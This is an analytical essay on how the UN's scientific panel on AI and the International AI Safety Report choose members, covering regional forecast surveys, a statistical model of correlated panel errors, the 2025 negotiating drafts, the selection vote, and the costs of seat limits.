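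Some people gave the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others gave the chance by a given year. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but asking for the year produced timelines 57% shorter. The regional gap may remain despite losing statistical significance, since a sample this small could easily miss a moderate gap.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap of 2016, which left out Europeans. The difference between Asia and North America was statistically significant in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it is probably real. But question wording again had a larger effect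 than region. One version produced a forecast of 17 years and the other 34.

In 2016, the Asian group forecast that machines would outperform people at everything by 2046, while the North American group forecast 2090. By 2023, the forecast for all respondents had moved to 2047. Part of the shift may reflect a different mix of respondents, and nobody can yet check the accuracy of these forecasts. Still, a panel of only North Americans in 2016 would have missed a view that the field as a whole later moved toward.

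The differences in concern about risk are less consistent. In an earlier version of the 2023 study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a median estimate of 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI among respondents who had studied in Asia, and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. But on another question, where respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, the Asian group was more hopeful. Its median for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for the North American group, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. A selection committee therefore couldn't use region to find more worried or less worried panelists.

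How much someone had thought about the issue mattered nearly as much as region. The median extinction estimate was 9% among people who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Worried people may think about the issue more, so this doesn't mean that thinking about it makes people worry.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, people familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread skepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress. One professor from China said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". Some German and British participants were also skeptical. The interviewers called their regional evidence speculative because they had so little of it.

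These interviews seem to conflict with the surveys, but both could be accurate. Someone can expect human-level AI fairly soon and still doubt that it would then improve itself explosively. Researchers who studied in China and now work in California may also think differently from those who stayed in China.

Researchers' views also differ by profession. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, found that safety researchers mostly wanted to build human-level AI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry had more varied preferences. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the survey is weak evidence about the size of the difference. It does suggest that a panel with many nationalities could still lack an important range of opinion if all its members did the same kind of work.

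None of these studies has much data on the regions at the center of the representation debate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared timelines by region, but only 72 of the people in that comparison had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, repeatedly polled 272 experts on AI risk, but among those whose region it listed, only three were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. These surveys therefore can't show whether African panelists would reach different conclusions.

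### When a mixed panel is more accurate

A panel's accuracy depends on how large each member's errors are and how far the members share them, so different opinions don't automatically make it more accurate.

Suppose *n* panelists each estimate the percentage of some set of office tasks that AI agents will be able to complete next year. Let σ be the typical size of one panelist's error (its standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two panelists' errors. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated. If it is 1, they all miss by the same amount in the same direction. The variance of the panel's average, which is the square of its typical error, is then:

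σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The variance of the panel's average is the sum of the *n* individual variances, each σ², and the *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of panelists, each ρσ², divided by *n*². If the panelists' errors are unrelated, this equals σ²/*n* and keeps falling as the panel grows, but if the errors are correlated, it can never fall below ρσ², however many people join.

In a hypothetical panel of 40 frontier specialists, each has a typical error of 10 percentage points. They read the same papers and rely on the same benchmarks, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average is 100 × (1 + 39 × 0.5) / 40, or 51.25, which gives a panel error of about 7.2 points. Ten such specialists would have an error of about 7.4 points, so adding the other 30 barely reduces the error.

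A second panel replaces 20 of the specialists with people who know less about frontier systems and have a typical error of 14 points. The newcomers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and 0.1 with those of the specialists. The specialists contribute 21,000 to the sum of the variances and covariances, the newcomers 18,816, and the pairs with one of each 11,200. Dividing the sum by 40² gives a variance of about 31.9 and an error of about 5.6 points. This panel is more accurate than the all-specialist one, even though half its members are less accurate individually than the specialists they replaced.

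| Invented panel | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 7.4 points |
| 40 specialists | 7.2 points |
| 20 specialists and 20 newcomers with mostly separate errors | 5.6 points |
| The same mixed panel, but with every correlation at 0.5 | 8.6 points |

The case in the last row should worry advocates of representation. If the newcomers learned about AI from the same sources as the specialists, they make the same mistakes and add some extra noise. With the other numbers unchanged, the mixed panel beats the 40 specialists only if the correlation between the two groups is below about 0.38.

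Nobody knows how strongly AI panelists' errors are correlated. Estimating this would take many predictions by the same people on questions that now have answers. But in the forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, so combining the two groups could not have canceled the error.

Whether averaging the two groups' forecasts improves accuracy can depend on the outcome, as the 2016 survey shows. The Asian group's 30 years and the North American group's 74 average to 52. If human-level AI took 50 years, the average would be off by two years, and the groups by 20 and 24. If it took 20, the average would be off by 32 years and the Asian group by only 10. Mixing the groups is a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which is right, but the average isn't always more accurate than the better group.

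### Why an assessment is more than an average

Panelists also talk to each other, and they write mostly prose rather than numbers. If one member knows that a model saw a test's answers during training, the others should drop the result rather than average that member's doubts with their own confidence. This is a good reason to keep some specialists, because 40 well-informed outsiders might all miss the same technical flaw, even if their errors are independent.

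The mix of people on a panel can also change how every member behaves. *Is the Panel Fair?* (Baccini and Re, 2024) cites a mock-jury experiment by Sommers and Ellsworth that compared all-white juries with racially mixed ones. White jurors in the mixed groups made fewer factual mistakes and raised more issues and evidence, so the benefit did not come only from what minority jurors added. A jury deciding one case is very different from scientists writing a report over several months, but the experiment suggests that the formula may understate what a mixed panel gains.

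Discussion can also make a panel's judgments worse. Once a famous member has spoken, others may adjust their estimates toward that member's, which makes their errors more correlated. A panel could limit this by collecting each member's estimate privately before the discussion, at least for the few questions that have numerical answers. It would then also know how much its members disagreed before they negotiated the text.

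### How to test for independent thinking

Nationality is a weak guide to whether panelists think independently, so Baccini and Re proposed looking at the connections between panelists directly.

One study examined three panels that evaluated Italian research in economics, statistics and business. A government agency appointed the first two, and a lottery among applicants chose the third, which served as a comparison group. The official rules asked for a mix of genders, institutions and research fields. Yet nine of the 20 economists on the first panel had helped found the same small political party. Most of the panelists at foreign institutions had Italian names, so they may have added less variety than the official figures implied.

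Baccini and Re mapped three kinds of links between panelists:

- papers they had written together, or with the same third person, over the previous 25 years
- journals in which they had both published
- universities, research centers, newspapers or blogs they had in common

Members of the two appointed panels were much more closely connected than members of the panel chosen by lot. The first appointed panel's 36 members had 1,190 papers and 781 co-authors between them. The 40 members chosen by lot had fewer papers (1,079) but more co-authors (1,271), so their collaborators overlapped less.

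Baccini and Re concluded that the first two panels were unfair, which is a strong word for the evidence. The lottery took place years later and drew only from people who had applied, and the agency might have had good reasons to pick people who had worked together. Co-authorship is also an imperfect sign of shared views, because co-authors can disagree and strangers can share a mistaken assumption. But the method is useful for finding connections that a list of nationalities would not show.

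Someone could use public publication records to run the same test on the UN panel. The fairest comparison would be with thousands of imaginary panels drawn at random from the applicants, with the same balance of regions and fields. If the actual members had many more links to one another than the members of a typical random panel, the selection had probably favored one research community. The test would have to give less weight to papers with hundreds of authors, which are common in AI and are weak evidence that any two of their authors know each other.

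Even the members of a panel that passed might share errors because they rely on the same sources. The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used Epoch AI's data for its charts of benchmark scores, capability trends and company revenues. A flaw in that data would mislead a panelist in Dakar as easily as one in Toronto. Looking for other sources of evidence might therefore make the members' judgments more independent of each other, perhaps as much as changing a few members would.

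### What the UN panel chose to emphasize

The UN panel's publications are the most direct evidence of what a geographically mixed group writes about AI. Its July report named general-purpose AI as its main topic and covered seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
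- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Tucker and colleagues objected that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave "much thinner treatment" to the inequalities and widespread harms of existing systems. They wrote that this emphasis mirrored the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They criticized the panel's method, not those members' integrity, because the panel had not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, and readers couldn't tell whether the emphasis reflected considered judgment or the panel's makeup.

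The complaint about method is sound, but the description of the report is only partly right. The panel's own summary puts the frontier first, with a "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The body of the report is more balanced. Of its eight general findings, three concern measuring advanced AI, the few developers that train frontier models, and AI agents. Another three concern unequal access, unequal influence over AI's development, and the local conditions that make AI useful. Each group of three takes up about four pages. The other two findings cover misinformation and human rights. Among the seven domains, AI science gets about four pages and economic effects only about one, which looks thin for a subject that affects every country.

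A reader can also match almost any passage to some member's interests. The warnings about catastrophic risk fit Bengio's work, the finding that AI can erode a shared sense of reality fits Ressa's career in journalism, and the passages on neglected languages fit Alhanai's and Korhonen's research. With 40 members from many fields, such matches would be common even if the panel had chosen its topics purely on the evidence.

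The co-chairs stressed different things when the report came out. According to Xinhua, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Their professions could explain the difference as easily as their nationalities.

The panel's second brief, published on November 22, had a very different emphasis from its September brief on loss of control. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the panel's advice that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and should choose based on the problem, available resources and national priorities. The panel said countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It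 also called data and its governance the most reusable investment and currently the least funded.

This is useful advice for a government that can't afford a frontier model, and a panel drawn entirely from frontier companies might not have thought of it. But the idea wasn't new in November. The July report had already said that narrow systems bring measurable benefits when the task is well defined, and that models with downloadable weights let countries keep sensitive data at home. It also warned that adapting such models can remove their safeguards, and that their makers can't monitor misuse. The two publications suggest that the panel took both the benefits and the risks seriously, not that its developing-country members had changed its position by November.

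Neither the July report nor the November brief can show that the panel's membership affected its content, because no panel with different members assessed the same evidence under the same mandate. The Safety Report is the nearest comparison, and it also stresses frontier risks, but Bengio chairs it too and its scope is narrower. Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. The September brief followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the November brief came out the day before a summit on AI safety that Barbados hosted with the UN. The governments the panel writes for had also asked it in June to pay attention to developing countries, and a panel of Californians writing for those governments might have chosen the same subject.

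Membership could still have mattered. Crippa and Bayer's IPCC study makes it plausible that a panel's composition affects its wording, but they had drafts and comments to compare. Tucker and colleagues asked the UN panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback. With these records, a researcher could at least see who proposed the warning about safeguards, who objected, and whether the members from poorer countries asked for the November brief.

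## How did the United Nations choose the 40 members of its AI panel?

The UN chose the panel's members through an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 applicants, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2. Governments had spent much of 2025 negotiating who should choose the members and under what rules. Negotiators added a limit of two members per nationality late in the process, removed it from what they called the final draft, and restored it before adoption. The limit produced a panel with 37 nationalities, though about a fifth of the members work in the United States.

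### From two committees to one panel

Governments decided in September 2024 to create the panel but left its structure open. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that followed. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began in January 2025, and governments went through the first full draft five times between April 1 and May 12.

That draft, dated March 19, proposed two committees. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, describes their tasks. The Secretary-General would appoint an expert committee of 20, which would define the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40, which would contribute to work that the experts led.

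Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) pointed out in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that the draft also asked for geographical and gender balance among the 20 experts, and that the 40 advisers would have served in a personal capacity. Their Oxford group proposed replacing the advisers with a council of member states. Under the draft, governments would have elected 40 people who had little power and could not speak for them, while the Secretary-General appointed the 20 who ran the panel. This helps explain why the draft did not satisfy governments that wanted more influence.

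A revision on May 15 merged the committees into one panel of 40, to be chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee of 20. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, member states would have nominated ten of the selectors, and a new Plenary on AI, a body under the General Assembly, would have elected them. The Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. Neither half could outvote the other, so either half could have blocked a candidate by voting together. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input.

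Less than three weeks later, the UN General Assembly draft of June 4 removed both the appointment committee and the Plenary. Instead, after giving due consideration to nominations from governments and others, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint.

Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society group, was only partly right to call the June draft a "clear regression" toward a more state-centric appointment process. The draft dropped the appointment committee, which would have included ten selectors not chosen by states, and gave the final decision to the General Assembly. But governments also lost the right to elect the other half of the selectors, and could now only nominate candidates and vote on a finished list. The Secretary-General's office gained the most power.

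### Nominations and the seat limit

The next three versions kept this basic design, and governments argued over two clauses in it.

| Version | Nominations from governments | Seat limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 draft | Due consideration, along with other nominations | None |
| June 24 draft | Due consideration, along with other nominations | Two per nationality |
| July 17 draft | Not mentioned | Two per affiliation |
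| August 26 resolution | Due consideration | Two per nationality or affiliation |

The UN General Assembly draft of June 24 introduced the nationality limit, barred UN employees from the panel, and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged. The July 17 draft dropped the nationality limit and any mention of nominations by governments. It instead added a limit on members from the same institution and a request to consider candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development".

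In their covering letter, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called the July text the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would go through unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day.

The resolution that the UN General Assembly approved on August 26 kept the July additions but restored both deleted clauses, so at least one government presumably objected to the July draft under the silence procedure. The change on nominations probably reflects the dispute Oweke described between richer countries and developing countries, which wanted a larger role in nominating experts. The July draft gave the richer countries what they wanted on this point, and the August resolution partly reversed that.

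It is less clear who wanted the nationality limit. Small countries had an obvious reason to support it, since Americans and Chinese could easily have filled an unrestricted panel. But the United States and China might each have accepted a limit on itself in order to limit the other.

The June drafts listed nominations from governments alongside "other nominations". The final resolution mentions only nominations from member states, so a government's candidate had a formal standing that a university's or a scientific academy's candidate lacked. That standing was weak, because Guterres had to consider governments' candidates but didn't have to choose any of them.

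The resolution's criteria were outstanding expertise in AI "and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. The resolution did not rank or weight these criteria, and it did not list frontier expertise among them. A Secretary-General could have used them to justify a panel of machine-learning researchers with a few lawyers or a panel of social scientists with a few engineers. Only the seat limits could be checked by an outsider through counting, and even they were open to interpretation because the resolution did not define "affiliation" or specify how to treat dual nationals.

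### The open call and the review

Applications for the unpaid posts opened on September 25, 2025, and closed on October 31. Candidates had to complete a form and send a resume of at most three pages, in English. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed three broad groups of expertise. The first was AI itself, including generative AI, safety, alignment, robotics, speech and planning. The second was applied AI, from drug discovery to satellite navigation, and the third covered fields such as ethics, economics and international law. These groups were broad enough to include both people who had tested frontier models and experts on smart cities.

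An unpaid three-year post is easier to accept for someone whose employer will cover the time. The resolution encouraged donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, but this would not cover the working hours that someone with a teaching job in Kampala, for example, would spend on drafting.

Even so, the call attracted over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. About 1.5% of applicants got a seat, whereas 18% of nominees became authors in the IPCC's current cycle. More than 100 countries had at least one applicant but no citizen on the panel.

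Guterres said the members were chosen after "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency), UNESCO (its agency for education, science and culture), and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to the panel's FAQ, reviewers first assessed every candidate's expertise, and the UN then picked 40 people based on that expertise, their disciplines, and the balance of the whole group.

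The effect of this order depends on how strict the first step was. If it set a high bar, region and gender decided only among well-qualified people. If it removed only the hopeless applications, region and gender may have determined most of the choices. The FAQ gives neither the pass mark nor the number of people who reached it, so an outsider can't tell whether the UN was balancing a shortlist of 80 or of 800. It also doesn't explain how reviewers compared applicants from different fields, such as a linguist and a physicist.

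The panel's "independence" can't mean independence from the UN, because the same three organizations that reviewed the applicants now supply its secretariat, which the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But Oweke recalls that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to that office and had hoped to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support, a much smaller role than choosing the members.

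There is no sign that the reviewers favored candidates who would be easy to work with. Tucker and colleagues have asked for a firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work, and their reasoning applies at least as well to the selection of panelists. The UN could ask national science academies to score candidates for the next panel, which would take over in 2029 if governments renew the mandate. This would cost little and make it easier to defend calling the panel "independent".

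### The vote

Guterres announced his list on February 4, 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly voted on it eight days later, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. Governments voted on all 40 names together, so none could vote against just one candidate.

The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favor of the list. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia, China, and America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the list.

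The American objection mainly concerned the UN's mandate, so it is weak evidence on whether broad representation helps or hurts a panel. The United States also objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which could be read as a complaint about its members, and criticized the selection as non-transparent. But in neither account of the meeting did it ask for more Americans or more frontier researchers. The General Assembly had also adopted the founding resolution, which already limited the panel to two members per nationality, by consensus in August.

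The complaint about transparency has some merit because the UN has explained little about the scoring. It would have been stronger if the United States had proposed a better process.

Ukraine's objection had more to do with who should sit on a panel. It abstained because of Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, whom its representative had described as managing a state-owned bank. According to his biography from the UN Scientific Panel on AI, his job is narrower: he is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Under either description, it is reasonable to question his independence from the Russian state. Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39 nominees.

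The case also confirms that at least one government's nominee got a seat. The FAQ does not say how many others did, which would be useful to know because the role of nominations was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations.

The vote is some evidence that governments will accept a panel that includes none of their own citizens. Members of the UN panel come from 37 countries, and one of those, the United States, voted no. So at most 36 of the 117 votes in favor came from countries with a citizen on the panel, and at least 81 came from countries without one. Those 81 governments may have been satisfied with a member from a neighboring country, and they gave up nothing by voting yes, so we can't infer that they will use the panel's findings.

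### Nationality compared with workplace

The United States, China and Germany each have two citizens on the panel, and 34 countries have one. Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest states in the UN, has half as many members as China. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

The balance changes considerably when members are counted by where they work. Kherroubi Garcia (2026) made this comparison in *Diversity of Thought and Experience* a few days after the vote. He found that over half of the panel works in Europe and North America, including nine members in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. Eight members are citizens of African countries, but he found only three who worked in Africa.

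A recount from the official biographies gives much the same picture. It uses the country of the current job in each biography, ignoring institutions that a member only founded and taking the first job listed when there are two in different countries. Haitao Song's biography names no employer, so the recount uses the workplace reported by the Associated Press. Four members can't be placed this way: Carlos Coello Coello, Awa Bousso Dramé, Bilal Mateen and Maximilian Nickel.

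| Region | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | 9 |
| Europe | 12 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 10 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Workplace not stated | – | 4 |

(Türkiye and Israel are in the row for Asia and the Middle East, and Russia is in the row for Europe.)

In the recount, eight members work in the United States rather than nine, and two in the United Kingdom rather than four. The difference probably comes from the people whose biographies give no location. If Coello Coello works in Mexico, Kherroubi Garcia's totals add up only if he put Dramé, Mateen, Nickel and Maria Ressa in the United States and the United Kingdom, two in each. The totals also depend on how members with ties to two countries are counted. Ressa is a professor at Columbia University in New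 York and co-founded Rappler, a news site in the Philippines. Counting her as working in Manila would reduce the recount's American total to seven.

The number for Africa is more certain, at three or four. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, works in Kenya, Vukosi Marivate works in South Africa, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende works in Uganda. Four others work in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States. Only Dramé's location is uncertain.

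Of the 36 members whose workplaces are known, 14 work outside the country that the UN lists for them, nearly all in richer countries. Half of the panel's members are citizens of the Global South, counting Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which negotiate with the developing countries at the UN. Only ten members (25%) certainly work there, or 13 (33%) if the three Global South citizens whose workplaces are unknown all work in their home countries. For the IPCC's seventh cycle, Carbon Brief found that the Global South's share was also 50% by citizenship but 42% by workplace. The two counts may define the Global South slightly differently, but the UN panel does seem to rely more on emigrants than the IPCC does.

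Kherroubi Garcia did not think this was bad in itself, because people who move abroad bring experience of more than one country. But emigrants may lack current knowledge of how people use AI in their home countries. The workplace column is a better guide to that knowledge than the number of nationalities, and it shows much less variety.

Applying the limit to nationality also let the UN choose more people who work in the United States. Six of the eight members who work there hold passports from other countries: Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. A limit of two per country of work would have forced the UN to drop six of the eight, and it might have replaced them with people who had never worked at a leading American university.

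### Which employers have a member

Among the five developers with the most notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, only Google employs a panel member.

| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Panel member on staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | None |
| Google | 12 | Joëlle Barral |
| Alibaba | 11 | None |
| Anthropic | 7 | None |
| xAI | 5 | None |

The four companies without a member on the panel produced 42 of these 54 models. Panel member Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business but now directs Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. Meta and Microsoft, which also develop large models, each employ one member, as does the software company Salesforce.

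Nobody has explained why the panel includes no staff from OpenAI or Anthropic. They may not have applied, their employers may have discouraged them, or the reviewers may have rejected them because of conflicts of interest. The UN published the total number of applications without a breakdown by employer. Even a rough breakdown would show whether any of them applied.

The affiliation limit has had less effect than the nationality limit. Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum, and no company has more than one. But the affiliation limit does not cover looser ties. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, announced that four of the 40 belonged to it. They have four different nationalities, and only two share an employer (ETH Zurich), so they are within both limits. Sharing a network is weak evidence of sharing opinions, and a rule strict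 enough to prevent such ties would exclude many good researchers.

The panel is also less varied by discipline than by nationality. Kherroubi Garcia found a clear tilt toward computer science and engineering, with two members from physics and one each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. His list includes no economist, although Leslie Teo used to be chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The shortage of economists may be one reason the July report devoted only about a page to economic effects. Replacing one of the seven computer scientists who work in the United States with a labor economist would have lost the panel little technical knowledge.

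### What a seat limit costs

Suppose a committee must fill eight seats from 14 candidates and has scored each candidate's expertise out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Country | Candidates' scores |
|---|---|
| A | 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90 |
| B | 94, 92, 90, 88 |
| C | 89, 85 |
| D | 86 |
| E | 84 |

With no restriction, the committee takes the candidates with the eight highest scores: 95, 94, 94, 93, 92, 92, 91 and 90. They average 92.6, and all come from A or B. If no country may have more than two seats, the committee must take the candidates scoring 95 and 94 from A, those scoring 94 and 92 from B, both candidates from C, and the only candidates from D and E. The average falls by about 2.75 points, to 89.9, and the committee has no choice of members because only eight people remain eligible.

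Other rules would cost less:

| Rule | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 92.6 | 90 |
| At most three per country | 91.6 | 86 |
| At least one per country, no maximum | 90.9 | 84 |
| At most two per country | 89.9 | 84 |

Raising the limit from two to three recovers almost two thirds of the loss, but either D or E then gets no seat (in this example, E). Guaranteeing each country one seat keeps all five on the panel, and the loss is still a point smaller than under the limit of two, because the committee can fill the remaining seats with the best people left.

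With 193 countries and 40 seats, the UN could not guarantee every country a seat, but it could guarantee a number of seats to each region. The European Union did guarantee seats by country on the panel that advises it on enforcing its AI Act. That panel has up to 60 experts, with at least one and at most three from each member state, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. With 27 member states, 27 seats are therefore set aside before anyone compares candidates across countries. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* complained that governments had "drastically restricted" the European Commission's freedom to find people with hands-on knowledge of the leading companies' work. The complaint is plausible for the smallest countries, which may have few such people.

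How much any of these rules lowers the panel's average score depends first on how many good candidates there are. Suppose C's two candidates had scored 91 and 90, D's 91 and E's 90. The unrestricted panel would average 92.8 and the panel with a limit of two would average 92.1, so the limit would lower the average by about 0.6 points instead of 2.75.

The UN had a very deep pool by this standard. If applicants' abilities follow a bell curve, the best 40 of 2,600 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the average applicant. A rule that excluded half the applicants without regard to ability would lower that figure to about 2.25, a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation. With only 80 applicants, the best 40 would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant. The same rule would leave exactly 40 people, who would be no better than average, so the drop would be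 roughly three times as large.

The loss is also smaller if the scores are unreliable. Let *r* be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability, with the rest due to chance, such as which reviewer read the file. If candidates from all countries are equally able on average, a gap of *g* points between two groups' scores reflects an expected real gap of only *r* × *g*. If *r* is 0.5, the loss of 2.75 points in the first example becomes about 1.4 points of real ability. Reviewers had to judge 2,600 people from a form and a three-page resume, so *r* was probably not high, and the difference between a 92 and an 89 would have meant very little.

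If reviewers also gave extra credit for famous universities, a seat limit might even improve the panel by correcting for their bias. But if candidates from A really are stronger on average, the gap between countries is partly real, and less of it will vanish.

A deep pool and noisy scoring do not help much when the panel needs a skill found in only one or two countries. Suppose it needs people who have trained a frontier model, and all of them are citizens of A or B. Without a limit, they could fill all eight seats. With a limit of two per country, they could fill only four. The same limit would allow only four of them on a panel of 40, because a larger panel would not increase the number of countries with the skill. More applications from C, D and E would not change this.

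Expertise in frontier AI is close to that extreme, since companies in the United States and China build most frontier models (The Next Web, 2026). But the people who work at those companies come from many countries, so a limit by nationality restricts the choice of panelists much less than a limit by workplace. In principle, the UN could have filled a dozen seats with staff from American laboratories without appointing any Americans, as long as no more than two came from the same company.

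The UN also gave none of the four seats available to American and Chinese citizens to people who build or test frontier models. Vipin Kumar works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer is a retired professor of linguistics and computer science. Song leads a research institute in Shanghai, and his biography emphasizes linking technical innovation with policy. Wang is best known for cloud computing. They may all be excellent panelists, but an American who runs safety tests on frontier models could have taken one of these seats without breaking any rule. The seat limit is therefore not the main reason so few members come from frontier developers. The choices that Guterres and the reviewers made within it mattered more, unless hardly anyone from those companies applied.

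## Can separate tiers or separate reports supply both?

Separate tiers or reports can include both frontier specialists and people from many regions, but so far they haven't given both groups the same power over the text. Dividing the work lets a body involve far more people than a 40-seat panel can, so the two groups need not compete for the same places. In the Safety Report, a group based almost entirely in Europe and North America writes the text, and nominees from a much wider set of countries comment on it. Another way to divide the work is to produce a second report with different authors. Two reports now exist, but they are more alike than the researchers who first proposed a pair intended.

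### Writers and advisers in the Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first edition that gave the chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The UN and the countries that had attended the 2023 summit nominated people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which was to meet at least twice per report to give feedback on drafts. If its members could not agree, the chair decided. Anyone who still objected to the near-final version could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

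The 2026 edition followed much the same plan. It had 33 writers besides the chair. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writing team had "full discretion over its content", while the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". Twenty-four senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups also reviewed the draft.

The edition's claim that AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks rests on an 80% success rate. Suppose Kenya's nominee objects that a tool that fails one time in five is not reliable. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collects this comment with all the others. The writers may agree and drop the word. If they don't, and the advisory panel's meetings produce no consensus, Bengio decides. If the word stays, the nominee can ask for a note of dissent, but if the note goes in an appendix, a minister who reads only the opening pages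 will miss it.

At least one nominee has dissented publicly. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ireland's representative published a short dissent from the interim edition of May 2024, calling its general tone "excessively negative". Tone is much harder to correct in a footnote than a number is, because it comes from many small choices the writers have already made.

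This arrangement is fast and produces a coherent text, but it depends heavily on one chair whom one government appointed. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that Britain had set the procedures on its own. The advisory tier also includes both academics and officials. In July 2025, the UK government listed professors as the nominees of Brazil, Chile, China and India, officials as those of Kenya, Switzerland and Türkiye, and a Sony executive as Japan's. When this group objects, writers may find it hard to tell whether a scientist thinks the evidence is weak or a ministry dislikes the conclusion.

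Governments can also lose interest in a report they don't control. The July 2025 list included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not name the United States among the nominating countries or explain its absence.

### A council of states above the experts

Morse and colleagues wanted to give governments more formal power while keeping them away from the drafting. Their proposal of April 2025 has three tiers:

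- **An advisory council of 40 states**, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four guaranteed seats, and by custom the leading AI countries would always be members. The council would approve the experts and the yearly report.
- **An expert committee of 15 to 20 people** with no current ties to industry or government, who would draft the yearly report.
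- **Four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts each**, on capabilities and risks, social and economic impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. They would supply the material for the yearly report and publish reports of their own.

The objection to "reliably" would have more chances to succeed here. The group on capabilities and risks would discuss the word first. It would be expected to include every credible position and might print both the 50% and the 80% figures. The expert committee would then have to reach consensus on the sentence. Finally, if Kenya held one of the council's 40 seats, it could add a footnote of dissent on its own or try to change the text, which would take a two-thirds majority (27 votes).

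Without a seat, Kenya would have neither option, and 153 UN members would lack a seat at any one time. The council would give its members much more power than the Safety Report's advisers have, but it wouldn't include many more countries than the 29 that the 2026 edition names as having nominated an adviser.

Removing "reliably" would probably improve the sentence, but the same 27 votes could also remove an accurate sentence. For example, the July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture", and many governments might want that phrase removed. If the council's membership mirrored the General Assembly's, the developing countries' bloc would hold about 28 seats, enough to outvote the experts by itself whenever it stayed united. The bloc often divides, as it did over policy recommendations. Still,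 rich countries that already feared political interference would have had good reason to resist this rule.

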